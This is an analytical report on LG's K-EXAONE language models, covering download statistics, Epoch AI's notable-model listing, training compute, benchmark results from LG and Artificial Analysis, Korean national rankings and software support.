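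Automated downloads also affect the comparison. Many software teams run tests automatically whenever someone changes their code, and these tests often download a model. Teams prefer small models because they load quickly and use few computing resources. According to Hugging Face's report, these automated tests inflate the download counts of small models. Some of EXAONE 3.5 7.8B's 228,000 monthly downloads may come from a few programs that someone set up in 2025 and left running.

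Mirrors and copies make a model's download count understate its total downloads. When another user converts a model to a different format and uploads it, downloads of that copy count toward the other user's total. Such conversions are common with large models, which most people can run only in compressed form. The AI Wire reports that of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen's own team published just 54. Hugging Face also doesn't count downloads from other sites or from a company's internal store.

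The download count also excludes people who used K-EXAONE only through a hosted service. FriendliAI offered one for free during the weeks when interest was probably highest, and it was easier to use than running the model oneself. A thousand developers trying K-EXAONE that way could have added only FriendliAI's own downloads to the count.

These distortions are large, but they don't account for the gap with the leading Chinese models. GLM-5.2 is as big as K-EXAONE 2.0 and had about 800 times as many monthly downloads. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, had 2.45 million downloads and 10,900 likes in *AI Trends 2026-07*. Even if automated requests made up nine-tenths of GLM-5.2's count and none of K-EXAONE 2.0's, GLM-5.2 would still have about 80 times as many downloads. In mid-August, both Chinese models had been on the platform longer than K-EXAONE 2.0, but this mattered less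 by late August, when LG's model had been available for almost a full 30-day window.

Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model from France's best-known AI company, had almost the same number of monthly downloads as K-EXAONE 2.0. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 3,240 for Mistral Large 3 and 3.31 million for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. Mistral's figure may be too low because its models don't always use the standard file layout. If it is accurate, it suggests that a very large model from outside the leading Chinese labs can get few downloads even when its developer is well known internationally.

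### Concentration and South Korea's position

Downloads on Hugging Face are highly concentrated. Hugging Face's spring report found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. About half of the more than 2 million models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. K-EXAONE got more than 40 times that many in a single month, which puts it well above the typical model, but most of the models with so few downloads are experiments and personal projects that nobody expected to become popular.

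The later Hugging Face report uses different cut-offs and finds much the same. By August 2026, 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire. No model released in 2026 was among the top 25 by downloads, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. K-EXAONE's absence from the top is weak evidence about its quality, since even the year's most successful large models were missing.

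Hugging Face's spring report names South Korea and France as competitive countries for popular models from start-ups, and describes the Korean government's programme as an example of national investment in open models. However, South Korea is not among the report's top five countries by all-time downloads: the US, China, the UK, Germany and France. Chinese models alone made up 41% of downloads in the year before the report.

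The report also finds that people mostly use models from their own region, often because these handle the local language and requirements better. If this is true of LG's models, much of K-EXAONE's modest download count probably comes from South Korea. Neither the public download counter nor the trending rank separates activity by country, so they can't show how much of the interest was international.

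## Inclusion in Epoch AI's list of notable models

Only Epoch AI's staff decide what goes on its list of notable AI models, whereas any Hugging Face user can help a model to trend. The K-EXAONE entry that LG announced on 11 January therefore reflects the judgement of a few specialists outside LG, and its significance depends on the criteria they applied.

### Epoch AI and its database

Epoch AI studies how AI is developing and, according to 권, has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's science and technology department. It began collecting data on AI models for a paper about the growth of computing power and has added to it since.

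The database as a whole is much larger than the list of notable models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes three overlapping subsets:

- Notable models meet at least one of Epoch's notability criteria.
- Frontier models were among the top 10 by training compute when they came out.
- Large-scale models took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.)

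Many other models are in the database only because Epoch came across them in its research, for example on AI in biology. The database contained 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to *Inclusion*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation that sets out the criteria.

Epoch AI's staff find new models by following the news, major labs' releases and benchmark results. Epoch also runs an automated web search every week. Anyone can suggest a missing model by email, and the documentation does not bar developers from suggesting their own. Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

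K-EXAONE was on the list within about two weeks of its release. Epoch's staff may have considered it prominent, or someone may have told them about it.

### What makes a model notable

To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data and have gone through actual training. A purely theoretical design doesn't qualify. Under the criteria in Epoch's documentation as of June 2026, a model is notable if it also has any one of the following:

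- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- historical significance;
- a decision by Epoch's staff that it is as notable as models that meet the other criteria.

To count a model as state of the art, Epoch needs good reason to believe that it was the best in existence at one task of genuine interest, usually because it had the top result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A model that beat all others at answering Korean legal questions could therefore qualify without being one of the best models overall, if the benchmark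 was recognised.

Epoch's staff can use their discretion to include models that the other rules miss. Epoch gives the example of a model that isn't the best at an important task but has an unbeaten combination of performance and cost.

Epoch has changed the criteria over time. 권 lists four: improving on the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance and significant use. 권 also found a fifth in the data, training cost, which Epoch had applied to 57 models, and suggested that Epoch might add it to the official criteria. Epoch has since added it and raised the citation threshold to 5,000. Its database page still gives the old threshold of 1,000, and includes training cost in one summary of the criteria but not in another.

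권's figures also show that most models got onto Epoch's list by advancing the state of the art or being highly cited, and few through significant use. Of the 935 models with a recorded reason, 469 had advanced the state of the art, 421 were highly cited, 74 were historically significant, and 43 had significant use. Some models met more than one criterion.

### K-EXAONE's entry

The reason for K-EXAONE's inclusion is unknown. Epoch's downloadable dataset has a field for the criterion, but LG did not say which criterion the model met, and neither did Asia Business Daily, DigitalToday or The Korea Times (2026) in their reports on the announcement. The reports also omit the date of the entry, Epoch's estimate of the training compute and its confidence in that estimate.

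Citations can't be the reason for K-EXAONE's inclusion, because LG had submitted the technical report only six days before the announcement, too recently for it to have received 1,000 citations.

Epoch appears to date K-EXAONE to 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that uses Epoch's data, counts four notable LG models from that year, and South Korea's science ministry names K-EXAONE as one of them. This fits a release in the last days of December, but it is only modest support for that date, because Epoch might have used the date of LG's public presentation on 30 December instead of the upload date.

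### How much computing K-EXAONE took

Epoch records or estimates the training compute of as many models as it can. For a language model, the usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

K-EXAONE has about 23 billion active parameters, and LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens:

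6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP

LG reports the same figure. The true total is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, and the calculation doesn't cover the later rounds of training with examples and rewards.

Using all 236 billion parameters in the formula would give 1.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times too much, because most of the experts are inactive for any given token. Training a dense model with 32 billion parameters, the size of EXAONE 4.0, on about 7.9 trillion tokens would take the same amount of computing as K-EXAONE's actual training.

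K-EXAONE's training compute is about 15 times Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model, but well below that of the largest training runs. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than six times K-EXAONE's total. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the database with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 66 times K-EXAONE's total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, is closer to K-EXAONE. By the same formula, it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly twice as much as K-EXAONE.

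K-EXAONE is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model by Epoch's definition. LG didn't claim it was one. Lee Jin-sik, who leads the laboratory's EXAONE team, called the release "a starting point toward a frontier-grade model".

Epoch labels each estimate by its uncertainty. "Confident" estimates should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. For K-EXAONE, "Confident" would mean a range of about 0.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while "Speculative" would mean a range from below the large-scale threshold to well above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch had little need to guess, since LG published both numbers used in the formula.

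Even with a reliable compute figure, it is unclear whether K-EXAONE met the cost criterion. If LG had used H100 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, the training run would have taken about 1.05 million chip-hours and cost $2.1 million. That is over $1 million, but it would fall short of the 1% rule if any earlier model had cost more than $210 million. Reasonable changes to the assumed speed and price could halve or double this estimate.

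### LG's five models

K-EXAONE was LG's fifth model on the list, and The Korea Times reports that no other Korean company had as many. The others were EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep, EXAONE Path 2.0 and EXAONE 4.0. All are language models except EXAONE Path 2.0, which analyses images of tissue samples for signs of disease.

When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers to list the one that took the most computation to train, so the five entries aren't simply different sizes of the same model. For EXAONE 3.5, it chose the 32-billion-parameter version, although the 7.8-billion-parameter version is one of LG's most downloaded models.

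LG has presented these listings as a mark of quality. *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"* (LG AI Research, 2025) described the models on the list as "rigorously evaluated" and said researchers had deemed them outstanding. The Korean press took a similar view. *LG's Exaone AI model matches DeepSeek in cost efficiency* (Jie, 2025) reported that a leading US institution had recognised EXAONE 3.5. After Epoch added more Korean models that summer, The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* called the additions a positive signal for the government's goal of making South Korea one of the top three AI powers.

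Inclusion is arguably a form of recognition, because Epoch has no obvious stake in LG's success, publishes its criteria and is selective. The latest AI Index counts only 102 notable models from 2025. LG had four of them, the same number as DeepSeek, Meta and Tsinghua University, while all of Europe had two.

In its documentation, Epoch describes checking models against criteria but doesn't say that staff test each one, so "rigorously evaluated" is an overstatement. A model can qualify because it was expensive to train, even if it performs poorly and nobody uses it. The list is unordered, so K-EXAONE has no rank on it, and Epoch doesn't present inclusion as an award.

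Inclusion also did little to set K-EXAONE apart from its Korean rivals. By April 2026, the list had models from all five original teams in the government project, including Naver Cloud and NC AI, which did not reach the second round. Inclusion probably means that someone at Epoch thought K-EXAONE worth recording among roughly a hundred models from its year, which is a real but modest distinction for a Korean laboratory.

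### How the list feeds national comparisons

Epoch's list matters in South Korea partly because the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses it to compare countries in its AI Index. HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count for both.

No Korean model appeared in the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index Report. EXAONE 3.5 was the only Korean model in the 2025 edition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025). Stanford revised the 2026 edition soon after publication, so there are two sets of figures for that year. The table compares figures from a chapter of the original version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), with those from the revised version, Stanford HAI's *Artificial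 Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Edition | Year of the models | US | China | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026, original | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| 2026, revised | 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1 | 8 |

Stanford published the 2026 edition of its index on 13 April 2026. Ten days later, South Korea's science ministry announced that Stanford would raise its count of Korean models from five to eight. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that the ministry had asked for further checks on Korean models. South Korea ranked third both before and after the revision. According to DigitalToday (2026), the ministry took the correction as a sign that the world was recognising the performance of Korean models.

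The correction left LG's count at four models and raised the other Korean developers' total from one to four, with one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. The missing models were already public, so the higher count reflects better records rather than an improvement in Korean AI between February and April.

The figures for other countries also changed, because Stanford replaced a copy of Epoch's data from 12 February with one from 22 April. The counts for the US, China and South Korea rose by a combined 17, but the number of models in Stanford's breakdown by sector rose only from 95 to 102. Part of the increase must therefore have come from changes in how models were matched to countries. Stanford warns that the data are a manual selection and "not a census".

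Comparing editions is even riskier, because Epoch keeps adding older models. The country counts for 2024 add up to 62 models in the 2025 edition, but the charts in the 2026 edition show 98 for the same year. Late additions therefore account for at least part of the apparent jump from 40 to 59 US models. South Korea's rise from one to eight is probably real, since the government project alone produced five of the eight, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

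### How open Korea's notable models are

권 used Epoch's data to compare how many of each country's notable models are open. The analysis covers 948 models, from 1950 to early June 2025, so it does not include K-EXAONE. South Korea had taken part in 17 of the models, compared with 634 for the US and 133 for China. But 10 of South Korea's 17 were open, or 59%, compared with 43% for China and 29% for the US. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Has the Highest Share of Open-Source AI Models*, which covers an earlier paper with the same counts, reports that no other country had a higher share.

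권's full report ranks South Korea 11th by total number of models, while the newspaper ranks it 10th. The difference is probably because 권's ranking includes a "multinational" category above South Korea, which the newspaper's leaves out.

With only 17 Korean models, a few additions can greatly change the share that are open. The newspaper adds seven open models from the government project in the second half of 2025, which would raise the share to 71% (17 of 24). Adding three closed models instead would have lowered it to 50%.

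The result also depends on 권's broad definition of "open", which covers any model with downloadable weights, even if its licence forbids commercial use. Of the 269 open models in the analysis, 55 had non-commercial licences and another 33 had other restrictions. EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep, both released under LG's non-commercial licence before the June cut-off, are presumably among South Korea's ten. Without them, the country's share would be at most 8 out of 17, or 47%. Other countries' shares would also fall under a stricter definition, so South Korea might still come first.

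## How the model scored in tests

Test scores are better evidence of K-EXAONE's quality than its inclusion in Epoch AI's list. LG ran its own tests and reported results on the benchmarks used in the government competition. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, ran separate tests.

### LG's own results

Choi and colleagues compare K-EXAONE with LG's earlier EXAONE 4.0 and three open-weight models from other developers: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which is almost exactly K-EXAONE's size, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. LG ran the tests on K-EXAONE in-house. For the other developers' models, it used official scores where they existed and otherwise ran the tests in-house with the recommended settings. The table shows a selection of the results, all in reasoning mode.

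| Test | Subject | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | 83.8 | 80.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 13.6 | 14.9 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.4 | 62.4 | 25.0 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 29.0 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 46.4 |
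| AA-LCR | Questions about long documents | 53.5 | 50.7 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| KoBALT | Korean language | 61.8 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting harmful requests | 89.9 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| KGC-Safety | Safety, including Korean topics | 96.1 | 92.5 | 66.2 | 73.0 |

In LG's full table, K-EXAONE beats Qwen3-235B on 16 of the 26 tests with scores for both models. It also beats gpt-oss-120b on 16 of 26, but beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 7 of 27. The result against gpt-oss-120b is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's model has half as many parameters as K-EXAONE and uses less than a quarter as many for each token.

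The four models scored about the same in mathematics. Their AIME 2025 scores are within 0.8 points of one another, which is less than the 3.3 points that each of the test's 30 problems is worth.

The gap with DeepSeek-V3.2 is much wider on harder tests. Part of the difference on SWE-Bench Verified may come from the agent, the program through which a model reads files and runs commands. LG used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public agent, while a developer's official score may come from a setup tuned to its own model. But Humanity's Last Exam is a set of plain questions that don't require an agent, and K-EXAONE still got little more than half of DeepSeek's score.

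K-EXAONE also depends heavily on its reasoning mode. With reasoning off, its AIME score falls from 92.8 to 44.6, compared with 56.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 70.3 for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. It does better with long texts. On OpenAI-MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage in a long conversation, K-EXAONE scored 60.9 without reasoning, and both rivals scored below 43. (The technical report's prose gives 65.9 for the same result.)

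### The tests LG built

LG itself built two of the 27 tests: KGC-Safety and Ko-LongBench, which covers long Korean texts. It also built CodeUtilityBench, a test of everyday programming work, on which K-EXAONE scored 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for EXAONE 4.0. LG researchers also appear to have co-written KMMLU-Pro, a published test of Korean professional knowledge, on which K-EXAONE scored slightly lower than EXAONE 4.0.

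For KGC-Safety, LG listed 226 risks, from incitement to violence to distortions of Korean history, and used ten test cases for each. Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that breaks any of them counts as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini grades the answers. One question assumes that North Korean defectors are not really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently, and a model fails if its answer accepts that premise.

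K-EXAONE's 96.1 on this test mostly shows that LG trained the model to meet LG's own standards, which the other developers were not aiming for. Some of those standards are specific to South Korea, such as compliance with its National Security Act. gpt-oss-120b scored well above K-EXAONE on WildJailbreak, which LG did not write. Both scores measure only the share of safe answers, so a model that refused nearly everything would presumably score very well.

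LG also published different KGC-Safety scores for K-EXAONE. Digital Today reports a score of 97.83 from the January announcement, 1.7 points higher than in the technical report. The scores for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B are the same in both, so LG may have retested only its own model.

### An outside check

Artificial Analysis ran several of the same public tests on K-EXAONE in reasoning mode.

| Test | LG's score | Artificial Analysis's score |
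|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 67.3 | 64.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 73.5 | 74.3 |

The largest difference is 3.9 points, on LiveCodeBench, where the two may have used different sets of questions. LG's scores for K-EXAONE on public tests therefore look reliable, but there has been no comparable check of its scores on the tests that LG built.

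### The government's benchmarks

LG reported that K-EXAONE averaged 72 points on the 13 benchmarks in the first round of the government competition, the highest average of the five teams, and came first on ten of the benchmarks. LG announced this while the round was still under way, and The Korea Times credits its chart of the results to LG, so these figures are not the ministry's verdict. Neither The Korea Times nor Digital Today names the 13 tests or says who ran them. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that benchmarks made up 40 of the 100 points in the second round, expert reviews 35 and user feedback 25. Artificial Analysis's results counted towards the benchmark portion.

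### Seventh place in January

In its best-known result, LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in January 2026. According to The Korea Times, this put it first in South Korea and seventh in the world among open-weight models. The other nine models in the top ten were from China (six) and the United States (three).

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on several tests, mostly in English, so K-EXAONE's ability in Korean counts for little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* dates version 4.0 to between January and June 2026, and the score of 32 almost certainly belongs to it. That version gave equal weight to four areas:

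- agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools;
- coding;
- scientific reasoning;
- general abilities, such as recalling facts and following instructions.

Artificial Analysis designed version 4.0 of its index to be hard. It had just removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, the mathematics test on which K-EXAONE had almost matched DeepSeek. It had also added tests of professional work, factual knowledge and research-level physics. VentureBeat reported that the best models of any kind scored 50 or below. The leading open-weight model, GLM-4.7, scored 42, ten points more than K-EXAONE.

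It is unclear whether the ranking included every model or only the best one from each developer. LG and the newspapers describe it as a ranking of models. But Artificial Analysis lists K-EXAONE twice, with and without reasoning. Ranking all such entries separately would produce many near-duplicates, so someone probably merged at least some of them. If the ranking included only one model per developer, more than six models could have scored higher than K-EXAONE. LG had reported both kinds of ranking for its previous model, EXAONE 4.0. In July 2025, according to Daum's *LG’s AI model EXAONE 4.0 ranks 11th globally*, it was 11th among all models and LG was 8th among developers.

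### From 32 to 14

Artificial Analysis has since published much lower scores for the same model. Its *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* gave the model an estimated 22 in August 2026. A later page gives an estimated 14 under version 4.3.2, which was in use from September to October.

| Index version | In use in 2026 | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | A leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 32 | – | GLM-4.7: 42 |
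| 4.1.1 | August to September | 22 (estimate) | 31 | Kimi K3: 60 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | 14 (estimate) | – | – |
| 5.0.1 | From November | – | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |

EXAONE 4.0 scored about 64 on the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use in July 2025, twice K-EXAONE's 32 on a later version. K-EXAONE's score is lower because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests, often with harder ones, and changed their weights. K-EXAONE beats EXAONE 4.0 on nearly every test in LG's table.

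The June 2026 revision shows how much a change of tests can matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, on which K-EXAONE had scored 64.7, because the best models had become too good at it to tell apart. It also replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with a harder banking test, τ³-Banking, and gave that 14% of the total weight. K-EXAONE had scored 74.3 on the telecom test, but LG's own figure for it on the banking test is 14.2. At a weight of 14%, that swap alone would take more than 8 points off the index:

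0.14 × (74.3 − 14.2) ≈ 8.4

By version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis had also removed GPQA Diamond, another test on which K-EXAONE had done relatively well, and added long office projects and questions about long PDFs.

The 14 is also an estimate. Artificial Analysis lists measured results for K-EXAONE on only four of the ten tests in version 4.3.2. Those four tests carry 35% of the weight, so much of the score may be inferred. The measured results are mostly poor. K-EXAONE solved 1.1% of the physics problems in CritPt. On GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing the work they produce on professional tasks, it scored 377, compared with 1,600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

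Comparisons with other models on the same version are more useful. As of late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE (Reasoning)* gives the model an estimated score of 14, below the median of 19 for open-weight models of similar size. That size class covers every open-weight model with more than 150 billion parameters.

K-EXAONE's relative decline is partly due to rapid progress by other models. When version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index came out in June, the best open-weight models scored 44. The update to version 4.1.1 in August raised scores only slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60 on it, three points behind the best model of any kind.

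### K-EXAONE 2.0

LG AI Research reported that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 70.1 across 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3 for the first model. A plain average of the 24 scores on the model card gives about 73 for the new model and 67 for the first, so LG must have combined them differently. The gain is six or seven points either way.

Two tests account for nearly half of the gain on the model card. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 94.4 on OpenAI-MRCR, up from 52.3, and 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, a test of safety on geopolitically sensitive subjects, up from 60.9. Its SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 49.4 to 68.2. Its average score on three mathematics competition tests stayed flat, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 83.8 to 83.5, although the new model is more than three times as large.

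LG AI Research describes K-EXAONE 2.0 as "broadly competitive with leading open-weight models", but all three rivals on the model card scored higher by the same plain average: GLM-5.1 had 74, Qwen3.5 77 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, about half as many as K-EXAONE 2.0.

The independent result was weaker. On 26 August 2026, Money Today reported an Intelligence Index score of 31 for K-EXAONE 2.0. That is nine points above the estimate for the first model on the version then in use, so 2.0 is probably a real improvement. But LG had fallen from first among South Korean developers to last of the four in the report:

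- Motif 3 scored 47;
- Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42;
- SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35;
- K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31.

Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, less than half as many as K-EXAONE 2.0. But Motif was eliminated from the government competition that month while LG stayed in, so the index score did not decide the result.

### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the leaders in late 2026

LG said in November that further training had raised its composite score on 24 measures by more than 70% in eight weeks. LG must have used different tests for this composite than for the average of 70.1 it announced for K-EXAONE 2.0, or combined the scores differently. A 70% increase on 70.1 would be about 119, and the tests behind that average have a maximum of 100.

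The individual scores are easier to interpret. 황 reports LG's own measurements on three tests of agent work:

| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software development) | 59.2 | 58.4 | – |

These results put K-EXAONE 2.5 level with two strong Chinese models, at least on tests that LG selected and ran. No independent score seems to have appeared.

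In November, Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교* ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, with 46 points on version 5.0.1 of the index. Tencent's Hy4 followed with 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33 and GLM-5.3 with 32. If K-EXAONE 2.5 matched DeepSeek and GLM across the whole index, LG would be back near the top of the open-weight ranking, though still well behind Moonshot.

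## Who built on the model and what outsiders said

In early January 2026, developers could try K-EXAONE by downloading it and installing LG's modified versions of the usual software, or by sending requests to FriendliAI, which ran the model on its own servers. The software became easier to install within weeks, but FriendliAI seems to have stopped selling per-request access by June. Few outside groups appear to have built anything on K-EXAONE, and much of the press coverage repeats LG's announcements.

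### Software support

Transformers and the main inference engines need specific code for each new model architecture. LG published modified copies, known as forks, for K-EXAONE. Forks let people run a model on the day it comes out, but users have to trust the vendor's code, and they miss later fixes to the original program until the vendor copies them over. A company that runs models from several vendors may need a separate installation for each. Once the original project accepts the code, everyone gets it through an ordinary update.

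Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM is the one engine on LG AI Research's model card that needed no fork. SGLang users needed a fork and also had to send requests in SGLang's own format, because the OpenAI-compatible format that many applications use didn't work with the version of Transformers that K-EXAONE required.

GitHub user qimcis, in *[Model] Support for new “Sovereign AI Foundation Model” project models*, asked the SGLang project in early January to support all five models in the government competition "without vendor forks". Like LG, Upstage and Naver relied on their own software. Upstage had a fork of vLLM, and Naver had built a separate system for its model.

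| Software | At K-EXAONE's release | Official support |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM | Official support | From the start |
| MLX (for Macs) | None | 5 January 2026 |
| vLLM | LG's fork | By 21 January 2026 (version 0.14.0) |
| llama.cpp | LG's fork | By build b7737, probably early 2026 |
| Transformers | LG's fork | By version 5.2.0, date unclear |
| SGLang | LG's fork | Unclear |
| Furiosa-LLM (for FuriosaAI's chips) | Unclear | Available, start date unclear |

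vLLM therefore took about three weeks. The llama.cpp date is less certain, but build b7737 of llama.cpp corrects errors in existing K-EXAONE code, so the first version of that code must be older. For Transformers, Hugging Face's *EXAONE MoE* documents the architecture as part of version 5.2.0. LG's model card didn't keep up with these changes. In mid-March it still told vLLM users to install the fork, almost two months after they had stopped needing it.

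For K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research again asked users of vLLM and SGLang to install forks. The model card still had this instruction in late August, although vLLM had added the model in version 0.27.0 by 11 August. The card also lists unsolved problems. SGLang users on Nvidia's B200 chips have to turn off one feature to stop the model's output from breaking down, and DSpark, an add-on module that speeds up output, doesn't work in vLLM.

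Official support is only a modest sign of demand, because vLLM's January release added ten new architectures and a vendor can contribute the code for its own model. The August release notes list nine code changes for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and one for K-EXAONE 2.0. The difference could reflect greater interest in Kimi K3, but it could also mean that Kimi K3 has a more unusual design that needed more work.

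### A version for Macs

The Mac version is better evidence of outside interest, because the developer who wrote it has no evident connection to LG. On 3 January, kernelpool (2026), in *Add K-EXAONE MoE*, submitted code to run the model in MLX, Apple's library for machine learning on its own computers. The project accepted it two days later. (This also means that the weights were public by 3 January, eight days before LG's announcement.)

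kernelpool tested several quantised versions on a Mac Studio, a high-end desktop computer, and found a fault in the smallest. In reasoning mode, K-EXAONE writes a marker when it has finished thinking and is ready to answer. The last column shows how likely each version was to write that marker at a point where the 8-bit version would normally stop.

| Precision | Peak memory | Tokens per second | Probability of ending the reasoning |
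|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 134 GB | 37 | 4% |
| 5-bit | – | – | 60% |
| 6-bit | 193 GB | 28 | 75% |
| 8-bit | 252 GB | 24 | 75% |

At 4 bits, the most likely next word was "But", which starts another round of reasoning. kernelpool tried changing the precision of individual layers but found no complete fix, and recommended at least 5 bits.

The 4-bit version is therefore the fastest per token but may be the slowest to answer. The 6-bit version took about 55 seconds, including its reasoning, to explain who Albert Einstein was. If the 4-bit version kept reasoning up to the 16,384-token limit in LG's sample code, it would take more than seven minutes.

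The fault also means home users need more memory. Going by the 4-bit and 6-bit figures, a 5-bit version would take about 164 GB, compared with 118 GB for the weights at exactly 4 bits per parameter. On a Mac with enough memory, though, K-EXAONE is fast enough for conversation.

FuriosaAI, the chip designer in LG's consortium, also publishes a 4-bit version and documents how to run it on four of its RNGD cards. This version uses a different 4-bit format from the Mac version and keeps the rest of the calculation at 16 bits, so it may not have the same fault. FuriosaAI gives no test results that would settle this. The version lets South Korean users run K-EXAONE without Nvidia's chips, which matters for a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. But because FuriosaAI is LG's partner, its version is little evidence of interest outside the consortium.

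### Few models built on K-EXAONE

LG, FuriosaAI and at least one MLX user have made quantised versions of K-EXAONE. Hugging Face lists five models and no datasets that cite the K-EXAONE technical report. One of the five is LG's own GGUF version. The real number of copies is probably higher, because anyone can upload one under any name and developers don't have to cite the report.

No outside group seems to have released a prominent fine-tuned version, which would be stronger evidence of use than a compressed copy because fine-tuning takes more effort and usually serves a particular purpose. No outside company or research team appears to have named the first K-EXAONE as the basis of a product or paper either. Companies often don't disclose which model they use, so private projects may exist.

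The cost of training is a likely reason. Full fine-tuning with the most common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (which tells the program how to adjust it) and 12 for higher-precision records. For K-EXAONE, that comes to:

236 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 3.8 TB

Training all of K-EXAONE's weights would fill the memory of 27 H200 chips, before counting the training text. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, would need only four. Methods that train a small addition and leave the original weights unchanged use less memory, but they still need to hold the whole model. Uncertainty about what K-EXAONE's licence allows may also have put some developers off.

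As a starting point for other models, K-EXAONE has been useful mainly to LG itself. The most substantial model built on it is LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which reuses its weights, and K-EXAONE 2.5 builds on 2.0.

### Access through FriendliAI

FriendliAI's *K-EXAONE Is Now Available on Friendli Serverless Endpoints* (2025) announced the hosted service on 31 December and linked to the weights on Hugging Face, which further supports a December release. FriendliAI was the only company to host the model from the first day. It charged nothing until 28 January and set no minimum number of requests.

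FriendliAI aimed the offer at people who already used Qwen3-235B or a closed model such as OpenAI's. According to DigitalToday's Hwang, the company said developers could switch from Qwen3 by changing only the web address in their code. That made the models easy to compare, but developers could switch back just as easily, so a trial during the free month didn't commit them to K-EXAONE.

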